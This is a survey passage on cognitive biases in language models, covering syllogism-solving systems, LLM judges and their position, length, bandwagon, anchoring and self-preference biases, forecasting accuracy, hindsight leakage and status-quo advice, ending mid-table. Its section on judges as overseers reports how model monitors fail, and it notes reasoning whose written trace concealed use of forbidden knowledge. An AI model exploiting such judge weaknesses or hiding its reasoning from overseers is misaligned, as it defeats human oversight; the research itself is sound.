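*ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (Muhamad, Lopo and colleagues, 2026) used Gemini 3 Flash only to rewrite each argument in a standard form, such as "All A are B". A simple program then looked up the form in a list. Of the 256 possible forms of syllogism, 24 are valid. The system made no mistakes on the English validity test. It also made none on the multilingual test, where an added step put the logical words into English. *YNJTC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (Fu, He and colleagues, 2026) also reports a perfect score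 with a lookup table.

Kartáč, Onderková and colleagues (2026), in *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, used Qwen3-4B to translate each sentence into a logical formula and a theorem prover, Prover9, to check whether the conclusion followed from the premises. Akinfaderin and Diallo (2026), in *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11*, took a vote across five combinations of model and prompt, and used a similar program, Z3, only when the vote was three to two.

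| System | What decides validity | Accuracy | Content effect | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muhamad and colleagues | Lookup table | 100% | 0 | 100 |
| Muhamad and colleagues, for comparison | Language model alone | 98.43% | 2.13 | 45.74 |
| Akinfaderin and Diallo | Vote, with Z3 as tiebreaker | 94.3% | 2.85 | 41.88 |
| Kartáč and colleagues | Prover9 | 95.29% | 3.21 | 39.08 |

The figures for the vote come from cross-validation on the 960 published examples, and the others come from the English test set. Other systems used no solver. *SEF-CLGC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) describes small models trained on logical notation, the best of which scored 27.80. Shaikh, Naqi and colleagues (2026), in *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, trained a small model on artificial syllogisms with a penalty for bias, an attempt to change the model itself.

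Content can't bias the lookup table or the prover, but it can still bias the language model that prepares their input. When Muhamad's team tested multilingual arguments with irrelevant premises, accuracy fell to 90.63%, partly because the model sometimes picked an irrelevant sentence as a premise.

In an experiment by Kartáč and colleagues on 500 examples, Qwen3-4B translated arguments into logic much better than it judged them. When the prover judged the formulas, the system had an accuracy of 95.83% and a content effect of 2.28. When Qwen3-4B judged the same kind of formulas itself, accuracy fell to 79.22% and the content effect rose to 20.21. The formulas still contained words such as "bird", so translation into logic had not removed the content.

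The tiebreaker corrected some errors and introduced others. It raised accuracy on invalid arguments with believable conclusions from 90.2% to 94.5%, but lowered it on valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions from 96.0% to 93.8%. Z3 overruled the majority 30 times and was right 19 times. McNemar's test gives z = (19 − 11)/√30 = 1.46, which is too small to rule out chance. In all 11 wrong decisions, Z3 rejected a valid argument because the language model had misread its structure.

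### How the score treats small errors

Kartáč and colleagues object that tiny content effects, including those that arise by chance, lower the score too much. The English test set has 191 items, or about 48 in each of the four combinations of validity and plausibility. A single mistake lowers the accuracy in one of these groups by about 2 points, produces a content effect of about 1, and reduces the score from 100 to about 58.

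They also calculated the content effect that an unbiased system would get by chance. If the system has the same accuracy a in every group, and each group has N items, the expected value is approximately

200√(a(1 − a)/(πN))

For an unbiased system that is right 98% of the time, with N = 48, this gives about 2.3. The system would score about 45, less than half the score of a perfect system. In their simulations, only four entries in the English validity test had a content effect significantly larger than an unbiased system's. The ranking is therefore weak evidence of which of the other systems were less biased.

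Another problem is what the competition counts as a content effect. In the notation used earlier for the accuracy on each kind of argument, its formula is

CE = ¼(|A_VP − A_VI| + |A_IP − A_II| + |A_VP − A_IP| + |A_VI − A_II|)

The first two differences measure the effect of plausibility. The last two measure whether a system does better on valid or invalid arguments, which may have nothing to do with content. A system that called every argument valid would get a content effect of 50, but 0 under Bertolazzi's formula.

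When Akinfaderin and Diallo let Z3 decide every case, it had a content effect of 26.28, but plausibility changed its accuracy by only 3.4 points on valid arguments and 0.8 points on invalid ones. Most of the supposed content effect came from Z3 rejecting nearly half of the valid arguments, whether or not their conclusions were plausible.

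## Language models as judges and overseers of other models

Developers often use a language model, called an LLM judge, to evaluate other models' answers because human evaluation is slow and expensive. A bias in the judge can affect which models rank highest, which answers are rewarded in training and which mistakes go undetected.

### How an LLM judge works

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes two basic formats for using a language model as a judge. In pairwise comparison, the judge reads a question and two answers, then picks the better answer or declares a tie. In single-answer grading, it reads one answer and gives it a score, such as 7 out of 10. The prompt can also include a correct answer for reference.

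Developers use the verdicts in several ways:

- Benchmarks rank models by them. MT-bench, for example, has 80 questions, each with a follow-up, and no answer key for most of them.
- Training can use them as rewards, in place of people's judgments of which answer is better.
- Automated systems use them as checks, such as to send a weak draft back for revision or block a message that breaks the rules.

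Companies also use model judges to measure their own progress. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, based on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

*Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) lists a dozen or so biases in LLM judges. The table shows five of the most studied.

| Bias | What the judge favours | Human counterpart |
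|---|---|---|
| Position | An answer because it comes first or last | Yes, people also favour options by their position |
| Length | A longer answer, even if the extra text adds nothing | Probably, though length often goes with quality |
| Bandwagon | The answer that most people are said to prefer | Yes |
| Authority | An answer that cites an expert or a reference | Yes |
| Self-preference | Its own answers, beyond what their quality justifies | Only loosely, because people usually know which work is theirs |

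Some other biases take their names from human psychology but have no real human counterpart. In people, compassion fade means feeling less empathy as the number of victims grows. Researchers studying LLM judges use the term for a judge changing its verdict when the prompt names the models that wrote the answers.

### Early results

Zheng's team tested position bias by having GPT-3.5 answer each MT-bench question twice, which gave pairs of similar answers. Three judge models compared each pair in both orders. The team tested length bias by taking 23 answers that contained a numbered list and adding a reworded copy of the list to each.

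| Judge | Same verdict in both orders | Favoured the first answer | Favoured the second answer | Preferred the padded answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-v1 | 23.8% | 75.0% | 0% | 91.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.2% | 50.0% | 1.2% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4 | 65.0% | 30.0% | 5.0% | 8.7% |

The standard prompt already told judges to avoid position bias and ignore length, so the instruction was not enough. The position test was also unusually hard. When two answers are about equally good, a judge has little besides their order to choose by, and picking the wrong one does little harm.

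Despite these biases, GPT-4 agreed with human experts 85% of the time when both picked a winner. Two experts agreed with each other 81% of the time.

Koo, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators*, tested 16 models as judges of answers to 50 questions. For the bandwagon test, they added a made-up statistic, for example that 85% of people preferred one of the answers. The table shows scores for four of the judges and for a judge choosing at random.

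| Judge | Chose the first answer in both orders | Followed the false majority | Preferred its own answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 24% | 25% | 24% |
| GPT-4 | 17% | 0% | 78% |
| ChatGPT | 38% | 86% | 58% |
| InstructGPT | 14% | 85% | 28% |
| Vicuna 13B | 32% | 81% | 27% |

People followed the false majority in 47% of comparisons, less often than 11 of the 16 models did. GPT-4 followed it in 0%, but it may have been reacting against the majority. The answer the false majority favored was presumably the better one in some pairs, and an unbiased judge would have chosen it in those.

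### How swapping two answers reverses a verdict

In an example from Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4 compared two answers about business etiquette in Japan, one by GPT-3.5 and one by a smaller model, Vicuna-13B. GPT-4 preferred whichever answer came first and called it more detailed. It pointed to the advice on dress and language when GPT-3.5's answer came first, and to the advice on titles and eye contact when Vicuna's did. Each explanation sounds reasonable alone, so someone who saw only one would have no reason to suspect a bias.

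A simple model shows how this can happen. Let d be how much better the judge finds answer A than answer B, and let b be the advantage it gives to whichever answer comes first. Its overall preference for A is

- d + b when A comes first
- d − b when B comes first

Suppose answer A is better than answer B by d = 0.2, and the judge's bias toward whichever answer comes first is b = 0.5. The judge's preference for A is d + b = 0.7 when A comes first and d − b = −0.3 when B comes first, so it picks the first answer both times. Swapping the order reverses the verdict whenever b is larger than d. Position bias therefore matters most for close comparisons, such as those between the top models on a leaderboard.

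### Judges that see an earlier score

A system that sends a rejected draft back for revision usually judges the new draft too. If the earlier score is still in the prompt, it could anchor the new one. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, using eight judges and 20 texts of moderate to good quality. The judges scored each text from 0 to 5, and a text needed at least 4 to pass.

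The team used three versions of the prompt. The first contained only the task, the text and the scoring guide. The second added that the text was a revision. The third also gave an attempt number and a prior score, which the team drew at random between 0 and 3.99. The text never changed, so the prior score contained no information about its quality.

The table compares the version with a prior score to the version with only the text.

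| Judge | Change in average score | Change in pass rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.706 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.411 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.269 | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.254 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.233 | −8.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.072 | −5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.025 | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.009 | +4.2 |

The drop in score was statistically significant for every judge except Llama 3.1 8B. The effect was weakest for code reviews. The team made about 192,000 calls but based its confidence intervals on the 20 texts.

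The drop may not be anchoring in the usual sense, where a lower number would pull the score down further. In a closer test on one piece of creative writing, GPT-4.1's average score fell from 5.00 to 4.36, almost regardless of whether the prior score was 1.0 or 3.9. All the prior scores were below the pass mark, so GPT-4.1 may have been reacting to the text's earlier failure. On a summary, however, each extra point in the prior score raised GPT-4.1's own score by about 0.27. The study did not test high prior scores, so it doesn't show whether a good score would raise the score of a bad text.

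The judges did not know that the prior scores were random, so using them could be reasonable. But it would defeat the purpose of a second opinion. If the second judge relies on the first, a mistake by the first affects both verdicts.

Kapetanovic and colleagues also showed how this weakens a check on another model's work. A company had used a small model to sort 441 messages into three classes according to whether they complied with its rules, and the model had got about half of them wrong. The team had GPT-4.1 classify the messages again:

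- On the 222 messages with a wrong label, GPT-4.1 gave the right one 21.6% of the time when it could not see the old label, and 11.3% when it could.
- On the 219 messages with a correct label, the team showed GPT-4.1 a false one instead. Its accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5%.

A warning to ignore the earlier label prevented the fall in accuracy on the second group. But with a similar warning on the summary, the score dropped by 0.457, slightly more than the 0.429 without it. A chain of thought increased the drop to 0.633.

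Human overseers can also be swayed by an earlier verdict. When the experts in Zheng's study disagreed with GPT-4 and then saw its judgment, they considered it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their own in 34%.

### Judges trained to reason

*Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2025) compared two reasoning models with similar models that had no reasoning training. The models chose the better answer from pairs that people had already ranked, and also answered factual multiple-choice questions. The researchers then added a false claim that most people, or an expert, favoured a wrong answer.

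The table shows how far accuracy fell, in percentage points, averaged over the four datasets of each kind.

| Judge | False majority, ranked pairs | False authority, factual questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 7.3 | 6.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 32.5 | 22.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 20.5 | 11.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 36.5 | 13.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B trained on R1's output (reasoning) | 27.8 | 19.8 |

In Wang and colleagues' tests of bandwagon bias, DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, lost less accuracy than its non-reasoning model, V3, on all four sets of ranked pairs. The reasoning version of Llama also did better than the non-reasoning version on three of the four. The paper nonetheless says that reasoning models tend to be more vulnerable to this bias. When the models were shown false appeals to authority, R1 again lost less accuracy than V3, but the reasoning version of Llama lost more than the non-reasoning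 version. GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, resisted both biases best.

False majorities had much less effect on the factual questions, where average accuracy fell by no more than 4 points on any dataset. This fits the earlier finding that biases are weaker when a model can work out a checkable answer.

The paper also reports that reasoning models favour whichever answer comes last, and suggests that they treat earlier text as preliminary reasoning and later text as the conclusion. Inserting "wait, wait, wait... let me think about it" between the two answers strengthened this preference. People have no well-known bias of this kind.

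But reasoning training may not be the cause, because DeepSeek-V3 preferred the last answer much more strongly than R1 did. On the ranked pairs, V3 was right 89% of the time when the better answer came second and 55% when it came first. For R1, the figures were 81% and 70%.

### When the named source changes the rating

Other studies change only the stated author of a text, which, unlike an expert's name or a majority's preference, is not presented as evidence about the answer. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had four models write 4,800 short statements on 24 social and political topics. The same models then rated their agreement with each statement under ten conditions. In one, the prompt named no source. In the others, it attributed the statement to a person, to someone from a particular country or to a language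 model, whether or not this was true.

When the prompt gave no source for a statement, average agreement was above 90% for every combination of writer and judge. When it attributed the statement to "a person from China", agreement fell in all four models. DeepSeek Reasoner, a Chinese model, had the largest overall drop, at 6.2 points. On international politics, agreement fell by 24.4 points for DeepSeek, 14.2 for Grok 2 and 2.6 for o3-mini. Mistral's drop of 4.5 points was not statistically significant.

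In one case, DeepSeek scored a statement supporting Taiwan's independence at 85% when it came from "a person" and 0% when it came from "a person from China". Its explanation was that a Chinese person would be expected to support the One-China principle. The model was therefore judging whether the statement suited the speaker instead of whether it agreed with the statement.

This result partly reflects prejudice about nationality. The ratings also measured agreement with a claim, not how well someone had answered a question. But they show that a judge can give the same text very different ratings because of a label.

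### Self-preference and real quality

GPT-4 preferred its own answers in 78% of Koo and colleagues' comparisons, but it was also one of the strongest models in the study, so a fair judge would often have preferred its answers too. Koo and colleagues tried to rule out differences in quality by measuring how similar each model's answers were to a reference answer, and found little difference between models. This is weak evidence that the answers were equally good, because a wrong answer can use much the same words as a right one.

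A better test of self-preference compares the judge's ratings with another rater's ratings of the same answers. In Zheng's study, GPT-4's answers won about 10% more often when GPT-4 was the judge than when people were. For Claude-v1, the difference was 25%. But GPT-3.5 did not favour itself, and the judges also favoured some models other than themselves. Zheng and colleagues concluded that they had too little data to say whether self-preference was real.

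Two models can also judge each other. Suppose model J gives its own answers an average of 8 and model K's answers 7, while K gives J's answers 7.5 and its own 7. Both judges prefer J's answers, so J may be better. But the gap is 1 point in J's ratings and 0.5 in K's. Real quality would affect both judges' ratings, so it can't explain the half-point difference. J favours itself, K favours itself, or both do. Only an independent standard, such as questions with checkable answers, can show which.

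A model may favour its own answers without recognising them as its own. A model trained to value detail will write detailed answers and also rate detailed answers highly, whoever wrote them. A judge may also favour text to which it assigns a high probability, and its own text will usually have one. In both cases, hiding the author's name would not change the preference.

In Germani and Spitale's study, three of the four models agreed less with statements when told they had written the statements themselves, although o3-mini and Mistral slightly favoured their own statements when there was no label. It is therefore hard to guess whether Anthropic's use of its own models made its estimate of Claude's contribution too high or too low.

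Self-preference may also extend to other models' text. In *AI–AI bias* (PNAS, 2025), Walter Laurito and colleagues had models choose between products, scientific papers and films based on pairs of descriptions, one written by a person and the other by a language model. The models tended to choose the item with the model-written description, and did so more often than a small group of human raters. This difference suggests that better writing doesn't fully explain the models' preference, although models and people may value different things in a description.

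As with self-preference, some of the preference for length may reflect useful content, since *InspectorRAGet* (2024) reports that longer answers in the MT-bench data won more often with human judges as well as with GPT-4. Not all model judges prefer longer answers. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), three of five judges preferred lengthened answers, while Claude slightly preferred the shorter versions and GPT-4o was nearly neutral. When the shorter answer was incomplete, all five usually chose the longer one.

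### Swapped orders, hidden sources and mixed panels

Position bias is the easiest to correct. Zheng's team ran each comparison in both orders and counted a win only if the same answer won both times. In the example above, where the judge's preference for A was 0.7 in one order and −0.3 in the other, this rule gives a tie. If the judge gives numerical scores, averaging the results from the two orders gives the real difference, 0.2.

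Requiring an answer to win in both orders can discard useful verdicts. Under this rule, Claude-v1 would have declared a tie in most of Zheng's comparisons of similar answers. *Judging the Judges* reports that swapping the order improved one judge's accuracy on MT-bench by 4.7 points but lowered three judges' accuracy by 6.5 to 11.1 points on a set of deliberately misleading examples. One possible reason is that a judge that is right in only one order is correct half the time on average when it gives a single verdict, but never when its two conflicting verdicts are counted as a tie.

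Swapping the order of the answers also can't correct a bias toward a feature of the answer itself, such as its length. Suppose A is longer and the judge gives it an advantage, l, for its length. The judge's preference for A is then d + l + b in one order and d + l − b in the other. The average is d + l, so the position bias disappears and the length bias remains.

Hiding the source works better against bias from labels. When Koo's team replaced anonymous names with the models' real names, the share of comparisons in which GPT-4 chose by position rose from 23% to 79%. Developers can also remove earlier scores from the prompt, which Kapetanovic and colleagues recommend where the workflow allows it. But removing a label leaves any recognisable style in place. It may also remove useful evidence when the judge has to decide whether a claim is true, because some sources are more reliable than others.

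Solved examples meant to correct a judge's bias may teach it a different bias. Wang's team showed judges five solved examples in which the majority was wrong. On one set of ranked pairs, this raised average accuracy from 47% to 74% when the prompt contained a false majority. That is higher than the 64% the judges scored when the prompt contained no majority. Because the majority always favoured the wrong answer in this test, the judges may have learned to vote against it, which would make them do badly whenever the majority was right.

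A mixed panel averages the verdicts of several different models. This helps when their biases differ, as when one judge favors long answers and another favors short ones. It does much less to reduce the effect of an earlier score. The eight judges in Kapetanovic's study had an average shift of −0.25 and a median shift of −0.24, so a panel of all eight would still have marked the texts down.

### Errors that judges share

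Suppose that each judge's score is the true quality of an answer plus an error with variance σ², and that any two judges' errors have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the average error of n judges is

σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

If the judges' errors are independent, ρ is 0, and the average of eight judges has a typical error about 35% as large as one judge's. If ρ is 0.5, it is 75% as large, and adding more judges can't bring it below 71%. The formula also leaves out any constant error that all the judges share, which averaging doesn't reduce.

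Zheng's data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on pairs of answers, suggest that model judges' verdicts are far from independent. When the model and the person both picked a winner, GPT-4 agreed with people 87% of the time and GPT-3.5 did so 83% of the time. If the two models had departed from people's votes independently, they would have agreed with each other about 74% of the time (0.87 × 0.83 + 0.13 × 0.17), but they agreed 94% of the time. Some departures may be errors by people, and the percentages cover somewhat different sets of comparisons, but the models' disagreements with people clearly overlapped a lot.

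The problem is worse when the judge makes the same errors as the model it is judging. For example, when Qwen2.5-32B answered directly, it correctly judged about 67.5% of invalid arguments with believable conclusions. A model with this accuracy would get 325 out of 1,000 such arguments wrong. An equally accurate judge would catch about 219 of these mistakes if its errors were independent of the model's, but none if its errors were exactly the same.

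A judge can also repeat an error from an answer it is grading. In another of Zheng's examples, the question was the total cost of some books, and the two answers were $115 and $295. GPT-4 chose $295 as correct. Its explanation listed the right amounts, $100, $90 and $90, but added them up to $295. When GPT-4 answered the question by itself, it correctly said $280.

GPT-4 judged pairs of answers to ten mathematics questions, each pair in both orders, and accepted a wrong answer in 14 of the 20 cases. This fell to 6 when GPT-4 was prompted to solve the problem first, and to 3 when the prompt included an answer it had produced separately. Solving the problem separately keeps the other model's mistake from influencing the judge, but doesn't prevent mistakes the judge would have made anyway.

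Training can make a shared error more common. If a judge rewards confident but invalid arguments, the model it trains will learn to produce more of them, and a second judge with the same weakness will score the trained model higher. A judge's overall agreement with people may not show much of this, because most answers don't involve the shared weakness. Developers should therefore also have people or a program identify the judged model's mistakes, then measure how often the judge accepts them.

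## Language models as forecasters and advisers

Anyone can check a forecast once the outcome is known, so forecasting shows how much a bias reduces accuracy. Advice is harder to check because nobody sees what would have happened if the user had chosen differently.

### How forecasts are scored

The Brier score is a standard measure of a forecast's accuracy. If a forecaster gives an event a probability p, and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, the score is

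(p − y)²

Lower scores are better. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25 on every question.

The London company Mantic builds a forecasting system from other laboratories' language models. Early in a 2026 tournament, it gave Abelardo De La Espriella about a 40% chance of winning Colombia's presidential election, while the consensus was about 30%, according to CNA's *AI startup Mantic raises $25 million for superhuman forecasting* (2026). He won, so the squared error would be (0.4 − 1)² = 0.36 for Mantic's forecast and (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49 for the consensus. If he had lost, the errors would have been 0.16 and 0.09, and the consensus would have had the smaller error. Because a single question is weak evidence of forecasting skill, researchers average the score over many questions.

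Suppose the true probability of an event is q. The expected score is then

q(p − 1)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term is the penalty for giving the wrong probability. The second term, q(1 − q), comes from the uncertainty of the event itself, and no forecaster can avoid it. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a forecaster who answers 70% can expect a score of 0.21. One who answers 90% can expect 0.25, the same as one who answers 50%, so overconfidence can cancel out the benefit of knowing which way the evidence points.

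Smaller biases worsen the Brier score much less. An otherwise perfect forecaster who adds 10 percentage points to every probability worsens their score by only 0.01 on average. A model can therefore have a good Brier score and still be consistently biased.

### How well models forecast

On 5 September 2026, an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Metaculus is a forecasting website, and hundreds of entrants had predicted political, economic and cultural events. AI systems also took second and fifth place. CNA reports that Mantic finished ahead of every entrant except a bot called laertes. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reproduces a leaderboard from 20 August, when laertes was already leading with 661 points to the runner-up's 621.

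Cup rankings partly reflect how many questions an entrant answers, which favours bots. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes a bot built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 that ranked 33rd against 1,130 people in the spring Cup. It also ranked 33rd against the 54 people who had forecast more than 75% of the questions, so all 32 people ahead of it were in that group.

Metaculus also runs a series that compares teams of bots with professional forecasters. In the second quarter of 2025, the bot team scored −20.03 against the professionals, where 0 would mean that both did equally well. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports scores of −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 in the summer. The summer difference was far from statistically significant (p = 0.935), but the four highest-ranked individual forecasters, human or bot, were all professionals.

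The comparison with superforecasters, the people with the best forecasting records, is similarly close. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a p-value of 0.41 for an entry from Cassi AI and p-values between 0.14 and 0.16 for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. With p-values this high, the institute could not rule out equal accuracy, but a test with too few questions can miss a real difference.

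Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the claim that language models forecast as well as superforecasters. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a financial interest in the answer. It argues that an AI system anchored to market prices will move whenever the market does, while superforecasters can resist overreacting to prominent news. Following the price, like following any anchor, is a mistake only if the system gives it too much weight. Good Judgment also reports that language models have not matched superforecasters in its client work, but concedes that the sample is small.

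### Biases in the probabilities

Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues found that earlier models tended to put the probability of "yes" too high. This resembles people's tendency to agree with survey questions. The Brier score does not show this bias separately, but researchers can easily measure it by comparing the average forecast with the share of events that happened. If a model's forecasts average 50% and only 40% of the events happen, its probabilities are 10 percentage points too high on average. Researchers can also reverse some questions, for example by asking whether a government will fall instead of whether it will survive.

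A forecaster must also account for how common an event is, as in the cab problem. Suppose a test detects 90% of cases of a disease but also comes back positive for 10% of healthy patients. The chance that a patient who tests positive has the disease is about 8% if 1% of patients have it, 50% if 10% do, and 79% if 30% do.

Jhang used these accuracy figures and base rates in a test of base-rate neglect, with 24 newly written scenarios. His measure relies on a convenient form of Bayes' rule:

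log-odds after the evidence = log-odds of the base rate + log(0.9/0.1)

The last term is the same for every base rate, so if a model's answers follow the rule, they rise one for one with the base rate on this scale, giving a slope of 1. If the model ignores the base rate, the slope is 0. A slope between 0 and 1 means the model uses the base rate but gives it too little weight.

In one of Jhang's later experiments, prompts that broke the calculation into short steps brought the error on such problems close to zero. This fits the earlier finding that reasoning helps when a model can calculate the answer. But most real forecasts don't come with a base rate. To estimate the chance that a government falls this year, a forecaster first has to decide which governments and which years to count, and no formula determines that choice.

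Inconsistent forecasts reveal an error even before anyone knows the outcome. For any two events, probability theory requires that

P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0

Suppose a model gives two events probabilities of 60% and 30%, with a 20% chance that both happen and an 80% chance that at least one does. The first two numbers add up to 90% and the last two to 100%. These sums should be equal, so at least one of the four numbers must be wrong. Jhang cites work by Zhu and Griffiths in which inconsistencies of this kind were smaller in larger models. He also cites Imannezhad and colleagues (2026), who reported violations of the rules of probability in 18.8% of GPT-5's probability judgments and 58.5% of people's.

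### Hindsight and questions with known answers

People who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how likely that outcome seemed beforehand. The American psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this effect, called hindsight bias, in 1975. It matters when someone has to judge an earlier decision fairly, for example when assessing whether a doctor should have recognised a disease from the first symptoms.

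A related problem affects how researchers test forecasting by language models. Asking about past events is faster than waiting for new ones, but a model may have learned the answers in training. One apparent solution is to tell the model to use only what was known before a certain date.

In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this solution on nine models, using resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus tournaments. The models could have learned the answers to about 200 of the questions, which resolved before the earliest training cutoff among the models, but not to about 275 that resolved after the latest cutoff. The team told the models to use only knowledge from before January 2023. A model that followed this instruction should do about equally well on both sets.

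All nine models did better on the older questions than on the newer ones. The instruction closed 48% of this gap overall. It worked best for business questions (91%) and worst for politics and geopolitics (33%). Li and colleagues suggest that heavily reported events such as elections are harder for a model to set aside.

The newer questions might simply have been harder. To check this, the team compared two models on questions resolved in the last quarter of 2024, after GPT-5.1's training data ended but largely before DeepSeek-V3.2's did. DeepSeek had a Brier score of 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204. On questions that neither could have known, GPT-5.1 was slightly better, at 0.21 to DeepSeek's 0.23. This is good evidence that DeepSeek's advantage came from knowing the answers, although it rests on only two models. (The paper gives DeepSeek's cutoff as December 2024 in one place and January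 2025 in another, but both dates fall after most of that quarter.)

Reasoning did not close the remaining gap. The gap was 0.086 for the three reasoning models and 0.064 for the other six when they answered directly, and 0.097 and 0.067 when they used a chain of thought. Yet the reasoning models' written reasoning did not mention later events in 98.8% of cases, so a researcher who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the instruction had worked.

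This differs from hindsight bias in people because Li and colleagues measured how accurate the forecasts were, not how predictable the events seemed. It is also a mistake only because the model was told to ignore what it knows, and a user who wants the best available answer has no reason to give that instruction.

The finding matters for companies that develop forecasting systems by testing them on past events. The Hindustan Times says developers give their systems snapshots of old data and rerun the same questions with different instructions, as if they had wiped the system's memory. A snapshot limits what the system can look up, but doesn't remove what the underlying model learned in training. The method is therefore sound only for events after that training ended. For earlier events, confident forecasts will score well even if the model could not have justified them at the time, and the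 developer may end up with a system that is overconfident about the future.

Hindsight can affect medical judgments too. Jhang, Matsuura and colleagues (2026) compared models' judgments of clinical timelines and found that knowing the outcome shifted those judgments in a way consistent with hindsight bias. *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?* (2026) uses hospital records to examine how later knowledge gets into tests of medical AI systems, including through the way researchers construct the cases. For example, doctors write a discharge summary after making the diagnosis, so the symptoms they choose to mention may point to the answer in a test case built from that summary. A model could then do well on the test but much worse with a patient who has not yet been diagnosed.

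### Asking for several estimates

People can sometimes improve an estimate by making a second one and averaging the two. Jhang tested whether something similar works for language models. In the main part of the study, he asked six model configurations for either a single estimate or five estimates with a weight for each, then compared the single estimate with the weighted average.

In one question, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol had to estimate the probability that Tomasz, who spends his weekends hiking with a camera and a field guide to birds, drives a long-haul truck and belongs to a birdwatching club. It answered 2% when asked for one number. When asked for five, it gave estimates from 0.5% to 5%, with a weighted average of 1.925%.

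The study covered anchoring, hindsight, base rates, the conjunction fallacy and the preference for the status quo. Before collecting the main data, Jhang published 45 hypotheses and the smallest effect he would consider meaningful for each. Eleven were confirmed in the predicted direction, but only one effect was clearly large enough to matter, and it was an increase in error. In that test, Jhang told gpt-oss-120b that something had happened and then asked how likely it was, so the right answer was 100%. Asking for five estimates moved the model's answer further from 100%, possibly because the request implied that the outcome was uncertain.

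A follow-up experiment separated the effect of asking for weights from the effect of using them. Asking for weights in addition to the estimates increased the average error by 2.75 points on base-rate problems and 2.05 points on framing problems. It also widened the difference between answers to two framings of the same problem by 3.88 points. But once the model had produced its estimates and weights, using or ignoring the weights changed these results by less than 0.07 points, so the harm came from asking for the weights, which changed the estimates.

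The method helped in one limited case, when three options covered every possibility. Asking for all three probabilities together and then rescaling them to add up to 100% reduced one measure of error, but Jhang could not confirm that it made the answers more accurate.

Averaging estimates helps most when their errors are independent, as with a panel of judges. A person who makes a second estimate weeks later may think of different facts. Five estimates in one response are much less independent, because the model produces each one with the earlier ones already in its context.

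### Advice that favours what already exists

Advisers can show status quo bias, a preference for keeping things as they are. ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) reports that Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović of the University of Waterloo tested chatbots for this bias by asking about climate-related decisions.

In one example, a political staffer asks a chatbot whether to make wind turbines pause during bird migration, which would reduce their emissions savings by 1%. The chatbot advises against it. When the pause is already policy and the staffer asks whether to repeal it, the same chatbot advises keeping it.

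The team wrote 24 such scenarios about animal welfare, biodiversity, consumer freedoms and equality. They varied the size of the trade-off from 1% to 100% and presented every version once as a new plan and once as an existing one. This gave 4,800 prompts for each of six chatbots. On average, the chatbots supported the plan about 70% of the time when it already existed and about 34% when it was new. Only 6.2% of the variation in the answers depended on the chatbot, and two newer models from 2026 showed the same pattern.

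The study also reports that the odds of support were 7.5 times as high for existing plans. The average support rates give a smaller odds ratio, (0.70/0.30)/(0.34/0.66), or about 4.5. The larger figure probably comes from a statistical model that compares answers within the same scenario. Both ratios describe the same gap of 36 percentage points in support.

Part of this gap may be reasonable, because repealing a policy can have drawbacks and a government's decision to adopt it may be evidence that it works. Another part may come from the yes-no bias that Cheung and colleagues found alongside omission bias in moral dilemmas, because a chatbot that tended to answer "no" would reject both the new pause and its repeal. Rewording some of the users' questions as "Should we keep the policy?" would separate these two explanations.

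The bias also depended on the subject. The chatbots were 4.1 times as likely to suggest an electric car to a user whose old car was electric. The researchers call this result tentative. They found no strong sign of status quo bias in recipes or home heating advice.

Earlier studies of status quo bias in language models produced conflicting results. Jhang notes that the models Malberg tested preferred change on average, while those tested by Horton and colleagues (2023) preferred the status quo. He points out that many prompts combine a label for the current state, a preselected option and a hint that someone recommends it. A model might respond to any of these, so two tests of "status quo bias" can measure different tendencies.

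### What the user said earlier

Most tests of bias consist of a single question, but people usually ask a model for advice during a conversation. By then they may have revealed their own biases, for example by insisting that a project will be finished early. *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Weerasekara, Kamarthi and Isaacs, 2026) tested whether such statements make a model's answers more biased.

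The study used nine biases from Malberg's benchmark and compared three conditions. In the first, the model received only the test question. In the second, the user sent a neutral message earlier in the conversation. In the third, the earlier message expressed one of the nine biases. Comparing the second condition with the first shows the effect of having an earlier message, and comparing the third with the second shows the effect of its biased content.

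The table shows the average size of the bias score in the first condition and how it changed.

| Model | Question only | Effect of a neutral message | Further effect of biased content | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
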